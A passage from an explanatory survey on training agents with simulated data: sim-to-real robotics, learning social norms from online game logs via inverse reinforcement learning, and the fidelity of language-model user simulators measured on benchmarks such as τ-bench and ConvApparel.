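These two experiments added simulated data to a fixed amount of real data, so the total grew along with the simulated share. A developer can use the results to judge whether more simulated data is worth generating, but not to find the best value of $\alpha$. Finding it would require keeping both datasets fixed and changing only how often training samples from each.

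The in-hand study instead fixed the number of simulated demonstrations at 10,000 and varied the number of real ones. For one test object, the gains levelled off after about 200 real demonstrations, and the best success rate was 93.3% with the mixture and 73.3% with real data alone. Training on simulation first and then fine-tuning on real data worked less well than mixing the two. A developer could reasonably start with a mixture that includes a few hundred real demonstrations, but should also train one policy on each dataset alone. Otherwise they couldn't detect a result like *Zero-HLM*'s, where the real data may have added nothing.

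### When less realism works better

In 2022 Truong and colleagues found that policies for guiding four-legged robots around buildings by camera transferred better to the real world when trained in a much cruder simulator. The more detailed simulator computed the movement of the legs and their contact with the floor, while the cruder one only moved the robot's body along the path the policy had chosen. Chua and colleagues call the result counter-intuitive. NVIDIA, which sells the processors that run many simulators, says that closing the gap "requires a high-fidelity, physics-based simulator", but this result is evidence against that claim for navigation.

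Truong and colleagues give two reasons for training a navigation policy in a crude simulator. First, detailed physics is slow to compute, so a policy gets less practice for the same amount of computing. Second, detailed physics is still wrong in places, so the policy can learn to rely on more of the simulator's errors. A simulated foot may grip the carpet in a way no real foot does, and a policy that relies on that grip to steer will fail outside the simulator. The crude simulator has no feet, so the policy can't learn to rely on their grip. The navigation policy only has to choose where the body should go, because a real robot such as Spot already has a controller for its legs.

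The crude simulator still had to accurately model what mattered to the task. The wall-sliding that Kadian and colleagues found in Habitat was also a simplification, and it ruined the simulator's predictions because it changed which routes were possible. Truong and colleagues found that a simple model of the robot's motion, fitted to real measurements, could improve learning. This is system identification applied to the path of the robot's body instead of to every joint.

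*Real2Render2Real* omits physics simulation and only renders images of the robot and the mug moving along plausible paths. A policy trained on 1,000 of these demonstrations did about as well as one trained on 150 real ones. This can work for behaviour cloning because the demonstrations already contain the right movements. Reinforcement learning has to learn from the simulator which movements succeed, and without simulated forces it could not distinguish a firm grip from a loose one.

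A developer should therefore spend effort on realism where errors would change which action is best. Aljalbout and colleagues cite experiments in which a model that was accurate near successful behaviour controlled a robot better than one with uniform accuracy. The positions of walls and doors matter most for a robot that drives to the kitchen. If the robot has to plug in a cable, the simulation must include details such as how the cable bends and where the plug touches the socket.

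### Gears and cables at the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning

Contact-heavy tasks like that one were prominent at the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin, Texas, in November 2026. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), a post on NVIDIA's blog, describes the company's announcements there. Researchers are using simulation to teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small parts. Isaac Lab 3.0, NVIDIA's framework for training robots in simulation, now works more closely with Newton, an open-source physics engine that can model cables, cloth and hands with many joints.

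The company MicroAGI, for example, is training a robot arm to swap Ethernet cables. Software agents build and calibrate the simulated scene, and the policy then learns inside it by reinforcement learning. Using agents this way automates part of system identification, which would save a great deal of engineering time if it works reliably. But Docca's account of the cable task gives no success rate.

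Docca reports that GR00T 2, NVIDIA's new robot model, completed 40 of 50 tasks at least once without demonstrations of those tasks. It averaged 71% success with one demonstration per task and 95% with five. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and "at least once" is a generous standard. If each task had ten attempts, a model that succeeded on only 15% of attempts would be expected to complete about 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. The averages are more informative, but a buyer would still need to know the number of trials and the test conditions.

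NVIDIA also reports that, on a hand manipulation benchmark, Isaac Lab 3.0 with Newton trained up to 2.5 times as fast as Isaac Lab 2.3 with its older physics engine. This measures how much simulated practice fits into an hour. Faster practice can lead to better policies, as the navigation results suggest, but only real trials can show whether a robot inserts more plugs.

Two NVIDIA papers were among six finalists for the conference's best paper awards. One describes a way to generate objects and scenes for simulators, and the other describes a way for a robot policy to use a much longer history of what it has seen and done. Their selection shows that reviewers valued the research, but not that the product figures are accurate.

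### A game-trained model on a four-legged robot

General Intuition, which trains on Medal's gameplay clips, makes a bolder claim about how little real data a robot needs. According to Silicon Canals, a model trained only on games controlled a four-legged robot after fine-tuning on eight minutes of real robot data. The robot used only a front camera, in an office where people walked about and new objects appeared. i-SCOOP's *General Intuition bets billions that video games can teach AI to act* adds that the company had collected the eight minutes of data on the street rather than in the office. The robot explored on its own and occasionally clipped a chair leg or a bin.

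If these accounts are right, the demonstration was a worthwhile test. The office was unlike the place where the company had gathered its data, and a robot that moves around a changing room using one camera must be responding to what it sees. But the robot was told to explore, so the demonstration didn't test whether it could reach a particular room. It also didn't test grasping. The robot clipped chairs, which suggests that it misjudged its own size or distance.

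The claim also doesn't mean that the robot learned to walk in eight minutes. According to PocketGamer.biz, De Witte, who runs the company, argues that people use the same kind of controller to play games and to operate robots remotely. If the model steered the robot as a person with a gamepad would, the robot's built-in software moved the legs and kept it upright. The model then only had to learn how this robot responds to "forward" and "left", and eight minutes of data could plausibly be enough for that. The shared controller would also make games a natural source of training data, provided that Medal's labels record exactly which button a player pressed and when, as The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026) says they do.

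Very short training on a real robot is not new. *Real-World Training on the Double* describes how Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a four-legged robot to walk in the real world in 20 minutes. Walking is a different task from finding a way around an office, so 20 minutes and eight minutes can't be compared directly. Still, the Berkeley result means that a small amount of real data alone is not evidence that games taught the robot anything.

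The company's own staff are more cautious about robotics in general. ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille* reports that Vincent Mitchell of General Intuition, who spoke at the Slush technology conference in Helsinki, described physical AI as still at an early stage. The article lists handling objects and controlling movement among the problems that remain hard for robots. It also says General Intuition has opened its models to a limited group of partners in games, simulation and robotics.

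One of those partners could measure how much the games contributed by fine-tuning two models on the same eight minutes of robot data, one pretrained on gameplay and the other on ordinary video. It would then send both to the same list of rooms in a building neither had seen, and count arrivals, collisions, and how often somebody had to step out of the robot's way.

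## Reading social norms from players' behaviour

A robot that keeps making people step out of its way may be breaking a social norm even if it never touches anyone. Game logs are a promising but incomplete source for learning such norms. They show huge numbers of people meeting, trading and fighting, but a norm consists of more than what people do, and the logs omit much of the rest.

### The parts of a norm

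In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that enough members of a group know and prefer to follow on two conditions. They must believe that enough other people follow it, which she calls an empirical expectation, and that enough other people think they should follow it, which she calls a normative expectation. Some people will conform only if they also believe they may be punished for breaking the rule, while others accept the expectation as reasonable and conform without that threat.

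When two people are talking in a kitchen, between the robot and the counter, visitors may walk around them because of a norm or because that route is shorter. A researcher could test this by having the pair announce that they don't mind people walking between them, then checking whether visitors do. People follow a norm only while the expectations behind it last, whereas they keep up a habit even when expectations change. A norm can also exist when hardly anyone obeys it, because people who would willingly follow it have stopped believing that others do.

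| Part of the norm | In the kitchen | What a game log may contain | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Visitors walk around the pair | Movements, trades, gifts and attacks, each with a time | Anything the game has no command for |
| Empirical expectation | A visitor believes that others walk around | Nothing direct | What players believe about one another |
| Normative expectation | A visitor believes that the pair would mind | Complaints in public chat | Opinions that nobody types |
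| Punishment | A glare or a sharp word | Attacks, expulsions, "enemy" tags | Voice chat, private messages, quiet avoidance |

Some game logs contain many punishments. In *Emergence of Good Conduct, Scaling and Zipf Laws in Human Behavioral Sequences*, Thurner, Szell and Sinatra (2012) used records of practically every action over 1,238 days in Pardus, a browser game set in space. Players were more likely to take a hostile action just after receiving one, and the same was true of friendly actions.

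Retaliation is weak evidence of a norm, because a player with no sense of right and wrong may retaliate to deter the next attack. Punishment by players the original act did not harm would be better evidence. A researcher could count how often uninvolved players attack or expel a player in the day after that player's suspected breach, then compare that with the same player's ordinary days.

### Conduct that carries over

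*The Unbearable Likeness of Being Digital* (Yee, Bailenson and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people in Second Life keep their distance and make eye contact as they do in person. In this online world without set goals, users steer avatars (the figures that represent them) by keyboard and mouse. Over seven weeks, six research assistants explored its 688 zones. Wherever they found people interacting, they ran a script that recorded the positions and directions of the 16 nearest avatars. They skipped dance clubs, classrooms and other places where the layout or the activity dictates where people stand. The 417 snapshots contained 835 pairs within 3.66 metres of each other, a common estimate of the limit of social distance in person.

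The researchers measured eye contact as the sum of the angles by which each avatar was turned away from the other, so 0 degrees means face to face and 360 means back to back. Male pairs averaged 140 degrees and the other pairs about 128. Pairs also faced each other less the closer they stood, which fits a theory that people offset unwanted closeness by looking away.

These effects are small. The correlation between distance and angle was −0.10, so each accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other. Male pairs stood an average of 2.36 metres apart and female pairs 2.34, although the abstract reports that male pairs stood further apart. Only the difference between these and mixed pairs, which averaged 2.09 metres, was significant. The real-world pattern is uncertain too. Yee and colleagues cite a review of 110 studies, of which only 27 found the largest distances between men and the smallest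 between women. The assistants recorded the avatar's gender, which may not be the user's.

Part of the link between distance and gaze may be geometry. If four avatars stand in a ring and face the centre, those on opposite sides look straight at each other. Neighbours are closer together, but each is turned 45 degrees away from the other. Since the study counted every pair in a group, it could have found this pattern even if nobody was avoiding eye contact.

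Economic behaviour seems to carry over more clearly. In *As Real as Real?* (2009), Edward Castronova, Dmitri Williams and colleagues used transaction records from EverQuest II, an online fantasy game, to calculate production, consumption and the money supply as economists do for a country. These measures changed over time as standard economic theory predicts. But when a new copy of the world opened with the same rules, its economy soon looked almost exactly like those of the existing copies. The researchers concluded that the game's code may explain much of the result. Code could also explain much of the conduct that looks like a norm.

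In *Dark Gold* (2010), Brian Keegan and colleagues studied EverQuest II players who broke the rules by selling game money for real money. Their trading networks resembled a real drug-trafficking network, probably because both had to balance secrecy and efficiency. The resemblance shows that people respond to similar risks in similar ways, but it doesn't show whether other players disapproved of the trade.

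Belaza, Ryckebusch and colleagues (2020), in *On the connection between real-world circumstances and online player behaviour*, compared players from different countries in EVE Online, a space game where more than half a million people mine, trade and fight. Players pay about $15 a month or cover the fee with money earned in the game, so real-world hardship gives them a reason to trade carefully. The researchers averaged trading behaviour within each of 106 countries that had at least 15 players. Players from countries with higher unemployment bought less and at lower prices. But trading behaviour accounted for only 2% to 4% of the variation in inflation, exchange rates and unemployment, so researchers can infer very little about a country from it.

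### Conduct that does not carry over

Belaza and colleagues also compared fighting in the game with the Global Peace Index, on which a higher score means a less peaceful country. Players from less peaceful countries destroyed more computer-controlled ships, though this was statistically clear only in the fullest model. These players scored lower on aggression towards other players. The models accounted for 11% to 23% of the variation between the 88 countries.

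The reversal depends on defining aggression as attacks made minus attacks received. In the country profiles, where zero is the average country, Russian players scored 0.38 for attacks made and 0.56 for attacks received, while Japanese players scored −0.30 and −0.42. Subtracting makes the Russians look less aggressive (−0.18) than the Japanese (0.13), although they attacked other players much more. The result therefore reflects who tends to attack first rather than how much players fight.

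Belaza and colleagues suggest that the game may give players an outlet for aggression, or that fighting other players is a social activity. Their data can't show which explanation is right. A pattern across countries also may not hold for the individuals in them.

The developer of ArcheAge, a Korean fantasy game, ran closed trials before the release and deleted every character and possession at the end of each. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) analyses the fourth trial to study how people behave when the consequences of their actions will soon be erased. The trial ran for about 11 weeks and left 275 million records of 81,174 players.

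Most players did not turn on one another. The game counts killing a character of one's own race as murder and penalizes it. Murders became more common relative to permitted fighting in roughly the last third of the trial, but only 334 players committed one in the final two weeks. Players who stayed to the end sent more messages and formed more groups on their last day. They also largely stopped completing quests and improving their characters.

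Players who quit early behaved worse than those who stayed. Kang and colleagues ranked actions by how reliably players did them more than usual on the last day. Killing other players ranked sixth among those who quit early and 48th among those who stayed. Neither group had any penalty left to fear, so that can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the players who quit early had lost their attachment to the game.

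Kang and colleagues had no real catastrophe to compare with the trial, so the study can't show directly whether people would behave the same way outside the game. They accept that claiming a one-to-one match would be naive. The study does show how easily a learner could mistake a response to the game's rewards for a value. For weeks, thousands of people in the log worked diligently at quests. A learner that took this for a love of hard work would have expected it to continue, but the players stopped once it no longer benefited them.

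### When virtual behaviour can stand for real behaviour

Williams, a communication researcher, asked in *The Mapping Principle, and a Research Framework for Virtual Worlds* (2010) whether people act in a virtual world as they would in a comparable real setting. If they do, the behaviour "maps", and researchers can study it in place of the real behaviour. Researchers need to test this for each kind of behaviour and each world. Later authors sometimes treat the principle as a finding. Kang and colleagues, for example, summarize it as the claim that people's behaviour in online games is not very far from their real behaviour.

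*Reviewing the potentials of MMOGs as research environments*, a study of the strategy game Travian, also reports that many behaviours are similar online and offline. Ducheneaut (2010), in *Massively multiplayer online games as living laboratories*, is more cautious. He argues that it may sometimes be too optimistic to assume that online behaviour maps directly onto offline behaviour, but that researchers should be able to explain where the mapping fails and allow for it. It can fail for at least six reasons.

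First, harm in a game is usually reversible. Kang and colleagues describe how a programming error in World of Warcraft let a disease spread from player to player. Some players healed the sick or quarantined themselves, but others deliberately carried the disease into crowded places or sold fake cures. Characters in that game come back to life, so spreading the disease was more like a prank than like infecting people in real life.

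Anonymity also makes other people's disapproval much less effective, because a player can often abandon a character with a bad reputation and start again. The game's goals can also change what an act means. Everyone who plays EVE Online accepts attacks as part of the game, and a player who never attacked anyone might be letting down their allies.

Players also choose their games. People who hate being robbed tend to leave a game that allows robbery, so its logs overrepresent players who don't mind. In EVE Online, the fee and the need for a good computer favour players from richer countries. In Iceland, where the developer is based, the number of accounts equals about 30% of the population.

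When a game's code prevents an action, players' behaviour does not show whether they have a norm against it. If players cannot open one another's bags, the game's log will contain no thefts from bags, whatever the players think of stealing. A learner could infer that players respect property, or it could infer that nobody minds such thefts because it has never seen anyone punished for one.

Finally, many punishments are not recorded in the data. Kang and colleagues had ArcheAge's public chat but not its private channels, where a player might well tell a friend off. When a group stops inviting somebody, the log shows only that the invitations stopped. Vili Lehdonvirta argues that the term "virtual world" is misleading because it suggests a self-contained place. Players also meet on forums, in voice calls and at work, and they can punish one another there.

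### How a misread loss reverses a prediction

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from what people do to the reward that would explain it. Its answer depends on what the learner assumes about the situation. Suppose it assumes that a player takes an item whenever

$$g - wL > 0$$

where $g$ is the player's gain, $L$ is the owner's loss and $w$ is the weight the player gives to other people's losses. With $w = 1$, the player counts somebody else's loss as heavily as their own gain.

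A player takes a sword worth 10 to them. The owner can win another in a few minutes, so the owner loses only 4. The weight $w$ that the player gives to the owner's loss must then be below $10/4 = 2.5$, so the player could still be very considerate. But suppose the learner values the loss at 40, as if this were a real theft. It then concludes that $w$ is below $10/40 = 0.25$, and the player seems to care very little about others.

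Now suppose the same player leaves alone another item worth 6 to them. Its owner would also lose 4, which the learner again estimates as 40. Later, outside the game, the player could take a colleague's phone charger. The player would gain 10, and the colleague, who has a long journey ahead, would lose 20.

| | Loss read correctly as 4 | Loss misread as 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the item worth 10 | $w$ is below 2.5 | $w$ is below 0.25 |
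| Leaves the item worth 6 | $w$ is at least 1.5 | $w$ is at least 0.15 |
| Value of taking the charger, $10 - 20w$ | −20 or less | More than 5 |
| Prediction | Leaves the charger | Takes the charger |

The second observation made both estimates more precise without exposing the error. The player's choices reveal only the product $wL$, so a learner that overestimates every loss tenfold will underestimate $w$ tenfold and still fit the game log perfectly. More play can't correct this, so the learner needs evidence about the loss itself, for instance from asking players how much they mind losing a sword and how that compares with losing a charger.

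A punishment missing from the log causes the opposite mistake. If the player expected to lose 5 in reputation by taking either item, the two choices imply that $w$ is between 0.25 and 1.25. A learner given the true losses but not the punishment would put $w$ between 1.5 and 2.5 and so overestimate the player's concern for others.

### Learning altruism from two groups of players

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington used inverse reinforcement learning on real players to ask whether an agent could learn a group's typical altruism from its play. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Based on earlier research, they expected the Latino group to help more.

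The participants played a simplified version of Overcooked, a cooking game. Two chefs worked in separate halves of a kitchen, and each scored points by delivering onion soup within 60 seconds. One chef had to walk much further for onions. The other could help by placing an onion on a bridge between the halves, but this took time away from making their own soup. Participants had the easier side in the first and third rounds and the harder side in the second. They were not told that their partner was always a computer program. In the second round, the program helped only half of them.

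In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White participants 0.14. Sharing varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21. Based on the study's test statistic, group membership accounts for about 4% of the variation in sharing. The difference was statistically significant only in the first round.

The researchers then trained one agent on each group's first-round play. They described each moment of the game by 18 numbers, such as the chef's position and whether an onion was on the bridge, and a small network turned these into a reward. Training repeated three steps:

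1. Train a policy by reinforcement learning on the current reward.
2. Compare how often the policy and the people reach each state $s$, using the difference $\mu_{\text{people}}(s) - \mu_{\text{policy}}(s)$.
3. Raise the reward for states that people reach more often than the policy does, and lower it for the others.

The agent trained on Latino players valued sharing more than the one trained on White players, both in the original kitchen and in six new layouts. Oliveira and colleagues also transferred the learned rewards to a different problem, in which an agent decides at each step whether to give some of its money to a poorer agent. Both agents valued their own money at 1, but the agent trained on Latino players valued the poorer agent's money at 0.27, compared with 0.08 for the one trained on White players. The agent trained on Latino players also donated more often.

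The transfer is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers decided by hand that "other agent has onion" should become "other agent has the resource". They also didn't have people from the two groups play the donation game, so nobody knows whether the agents play it as those people would. The paper recommends that test. It also cites Lee Cronk's finding that Maasai men played a trust game differently when it was framed as a local gift-giving tradition, which suggests that a value learned in one setting may not hold in another.

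Cultural background may not account for the whole difference in sharing between the groups. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and Oliveira and colleagues name gender and political leaning as two other influences on participants' behaviour. Sharing also varied so much within each group that an agent that relied on either group's average would often misjudge a stranger. Participants had little at stake, since their pay didn't depend on how many soups they delivered.

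Participants whom the program had helped in the second round shared about twice as much in the third as in the first, while the others hardly changed. Seeing somebody help may have changed what they expected of other players, which is how a norm would work on Bicchieri's account, though they may also have been returning a favour. The researchers trained the agents only on the first round, so each agent learned a fixed preference for sharing and could not learn that people share more after others have shared with them.

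### When players know they are training an AI

People may also behave differently once they know that an AI will learn from them. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so rejecting an unfair split costs that player money.

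The researchers ran five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people and payouts of $1 to $6. They told some participants that their decisions would teach an AI to play. Those participants were consistently more willing to give up money to hold out for a fair share, and they remained so after the researchers told them that the training had ended.

The researchers did not ask participants about their motives, so we can't conclude that they rejected unfair offers because they wanted AI to be fair. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says that participants may have followed a natural tendency to reject such offers, without thinking about the future. If they were instead trying to set a good example, their choices are better evidence of what they think people should do than of what they do themselves. A dataset that records only "accept" or "reject" can't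 distinguish these explanations.

Thurner and colleagues count it as an advantage of Pardus that players aren't reminded of the logging, so it doesn't influence what they do. Asking players for proper consent to AI training would remove that advantage. Developers should still ask, but they should record what each player knew and when. They could then estimate how much the request changed players' behaviour by comparing the same players before and after it.

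### Which norms game data can support

The evidence is strongest for norms of the game itself. For an agent that will play alongside people, the game is the real setting, so nothing has to map onto anything else. The further a norm's stakes lie outside the game, the less a log can contribute:

| Norm | What a log can support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How a team divides what it wins | Rules for an agent that plays the same game | The stakes and many of the punishments occur in the game |
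| How far apart to stand while talking | A first guess to test with people | Avatars show a similar pattern, but only faintly |
| Returning favours and injuries | That people tend to do it, but not how strongly | The pattern is clear in Pardus, where the stakes are low |
| Whether to hurt people or take their property | Almost nothing | Harm is reversible, and fighting is often the point |
| Respecting locked doors and private letters | Nothing if the code prevents every breach | Players had no choice to make |
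| How customs differ between cultural groups | Ideas for a real-world study | Differences are small, and players are not typical of their group |

The Second Life data could suggest that the robot in the kitchen should stand about two metres from somebody during a conversation. The data don't show whether it may pass between two people who are talking, because Yee and colleagues recorded where avatars stood but not how anyone reacted to an interruption.

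A developer can fill in some of what is missing by asking players directly, using a method that Bicchieri developed for field research. Researchers first ask people what they do and what they think others should do. Participants then guess how most others answered, and the researchers pay for accurate guesses so that people don't just give the polite reply. The guesses measure the two kinds of expectation. To test whether these expectations affect behaviour, the researchers describe a place where most people break the rule, or where nobody minds if it is broken, and ask what a person there would do. Answers about an imaginary case may still differ from real conduct, so the developer should compare them with the same players' logged behaviour, and eventually with what people do when a real robot needs to get past.

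## Using language models and scripted crowds to stand in for people

Asking people what they expect of one another takes time, as does having them talk to an agent while it learns. Wang and colleagues' training in mock software took up to about 98,000 runs. A human customer in each run would have meant roughly 200 times as many conversations as the 495 that Zhou and colleagues collected from 451 people. Developers therefore have a language model play the customer, or fill a virtual corridor with pedestrians that follow a simple rule. Simulated people are cheap and always available, and a half-trained agent can't harm them.

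### Setting up a simulated user

A user simulator for the shop with the cracked kettle needs four things, which the developer usually writes into its prompt:

| Part | Example | Likely result if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Writes short messages and is in a hurry | Every customer sounds the same |
| Goal | A $40 refund for the kettle, keeping the mugs | The customer accepts whatever the agent offers |
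| Private information | Her name, her email address and both kettle orders | The model makes up an order number |
| Rules for speaking and stopping | Give the order number only if asked, and leave after the refund or three useless replies | The first message contains everything, and the customer never gives up |

The agent sees only the customer's messages. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) likewise gave each simulated user an aim that the assistant couldn't see. Each simulated conversation ended when the simulator produced a stop marker or after five user turns. Of the real conversations they worked from, 91% had five or fewer user turns.

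Written rules don't guarantee that a simulated customer will behave realistically. In *ConvApparel*, Google researchers Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) told a simulated shopper to quit if it felt "overly annoyed", but such a rule has no effect on a model that never acts annoyed.

### Scoring simulators against people

Zhou and colleagues had three separate groups of people play the customer in the 165 tasks of τ-bench, so each task has three human conversations. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent in every conversation. Afterwards, the people rated the agent in a survey, and language models rated it too.

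The researchers compared people and simulators on simple counts, such as the share of messages with a polite word. For a behaviour that people show at rate $H$ and the simulator at rate $M$, the Sørensen–Dice score is

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

If people show a behaviour at a rate of 40 and the simulator at a rate of 80, the score is $2 \times 40 / 120 \times 100 \approx 66.7$. The score would be the same if the rates were reversed. In the real data, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 6.7.

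The User-Sim Index averages six parts, each out of 100. Four are averages of Dice scores. The fifth measures whether the agent succeeds about as often with the simulator as with people. To calculate it, the researchers sort the tasks into groups $b$ by difficulty and find the calibration error

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b w_b \left| p_{\text{sim}}(b) - p_{\text{human}}(b) \right|$$

where $w_b$ is the share of tasks in the group and $p$ is the agent's success rate. They then subtract the error from 1 and multiply by 100. The sixth part measures how closely a model's survey ratings match people's ratings of the same conversations. The best simulator was DeepSeek-V3.1:

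| Part of the index | What it covers | People compared with people | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, repetition, dashes | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information pattern | How much detail customers give, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Doubt, certainty and questions | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Error reaction | Frustration, accusations, changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 |
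| Outcome calibration | The agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Evaluation | Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| User-Sim Index | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Communication style accounts for about 42% of the gap between 76.0 and 92.7, although it probably matters less to an agent than what the customer reveals. A buyer comparing simulators should therefore look at the separate parts.

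The Dice score also gives odd results for rare behaviours. On a subset of 50 tasks, people used a dash in 1.7% of their messages and GPT-5-mini in 59%, which gives a score of 5.6. A simulator that never used a dash would score 0, even though its rate would be much closer to the human one. Because the counts are averages, a simulator whose customers are all slightly annoyed could match a population in which a few are furious and the rest are calm.

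### Easy mode

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but in up to 77.8% of those with simulators. Zhou and colleagues call this "easy mode". In one retail task, the human customer gave just a name and postcode when asked for details, couldn't say which order was involved, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o played the same customer in full sentences and finished in three turns.

A simulator can be difficult without being realistic. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or produce human-like speech all brought the agent's success rate below 63.6%, but their index scores were only 46.9 to 67.2. Zhou and colleagues think these models followed the task instructions badly.

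These success rates come from τ-bench's reward checker, which people often disagreed with. They said that 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures were successful, and that 33% of those it passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. The same checker scored people's and simulators' conversations, so the easy-mode difference is still real, but neither success rate shows how many customers got what they wanted.

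Using a model to fill in the survey doesn't solve this problem. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's resemblance to a human higher than people did, by 55% of the length of the scale. A developer who used such ratings as a reward would be training the agent to meet too low a standard.

### Which people the simulators represent worst

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, asked whether a simulator represents some people better than others. They first had GPT-4o serve simulated customers in all 115 retail tasks of τ-bench. It succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. That difference of almost 9 points comes entirely from the choice of simulator, so two agents tested with different simulators can't be ranked by their scores. (It is a rough figure, because each rate varied by about 3 points between runs.)

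The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person completed four of 18 retail tasks with the same agent. The calibration error below, in percentage points, is the average difference between the agent's success rates with people and with simulated customers. All of these participants were between 18 and 34:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
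|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| United States, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The simulator was the poorest substitute for Indian participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between AAVE and Standard American English (SAE) speakers was. Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with SAE speakers and 39.4% with AAVE speakers. Among people over 55, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. All the SAE speakers were White and all the AAVE speakers were Black, so the study can't fully separate dialect from other differences between the groups.

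The calibration errors are probably somewhat too high for every group. Seshadri and colleagues sorted tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs. People then succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks where the agent had failed all five. An agent with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, since $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$, so some of these tasks were easier than the five failures suggested. This doesn't explain the differences between groups, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated runs.

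Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations but in only 24.5% of those with people, where the customer had usually misunderstood something or left something out. A team that studied only simulated failures would work on the agent's errors and overlook its trouble with confused customers.

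### Why a more capable model may not imitate people better

In a blog post also called *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) blame assistant training. Developers train language models to be helpful, so the models learn to answer politely, include every relevant detail and stay patient when someone is confused. A real customer may instead type half a sentence and then lose their temper. More of this training makes a better assistant but can make these habits harder to drop when the model plays a customer.

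The results fit this explanation. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, slightly ahead of GPT-5.1 at 73.5 and GPT-5 at 72.4. More capable models were reliably better simulators only within the GPT family. When Suh and colleagues trained assistants with role-playing simulators built on stronger and larger models, they found no significant improvement in the assistants.

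Prompting the model to behave like a real customer is also difficult. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a prompt telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and get frustrated after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They tested only one prompt on 50 tasks, so a better prompt might still work.

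An agent that trains with simulated customers who usually volunteer the details has little reason to learn to ask questions. Suppose a customer has ordered two kettles and one is broken. She says which one in 90% of simulated conversations but only 20% of real ones. An agent that asks when she doesn't say will always get it right. An agent that guesses will be right half the time, so it will choose the wrong kettle in only 5% of simulated conversations but 40% of real ones.

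| | Simulated customers | Real customers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that guesses | 95% | 60% |
| Agent that asks | 100% | 100% |
| Benefit of asking | 5 points | 40 points |

Asking is worth eight times as much with real customers as with simulated ones, so training in simulation greatly understates its value. The agent would also get little practice noticing when a customer is about to give up. In one of Zhou and colleagues' airline tasks, the agent looked up the wrong booking. The human customer curtly repeated that it was wrong, while the simulated one apologized and suggested something else for the agent to do. An agent used to such helpful replies may not recognize a curt one as a sign that it should start over.

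### Simulators grounded in real conversations

Developers can instead train the simulator on what real users wrote. For ConvApparel, Meshi and colleagues collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. About a fifth of the shopping tasks used a deliberately bad assistant that misread keywords and went off topic. Participants reported frustration with it more than twice as often as with the good one.

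The researchers compared three simulators based on Google's Gemini models. The first had only written instructions, the second also received three similar human conversations at each turn, and the third was fine-tuned on the dataset. The two that used human data behaved more like people on most measures, such as message length and how often shoppers accepted a recommendation.

A harder test was to train these two simulators only on conversations with the good assistant and then have them talk to the bad one. Both showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. The simulator with only written instructions stayed polite and patient. This is good evidence that the other two learned something from human data about how customers react, though the test covered only one kind of bad assistant.

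All three were still easy to detect. A classifier trained to distinguish human from simulated conversations gave the simulated ones an average probability of 0.004 of being human, and even a simple classifier based on counts of words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. Some of the clues, such as flawless grammar, may not affect an agent's training. Meshi and Goldman say nobody yet knows how realistic a simulator has to be.

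Suh and colleagues trained assistants with two different user simulators and tested the assistants with people. One simulator was a model told to play a user, and the other was the same model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. In the test, 283 participants worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

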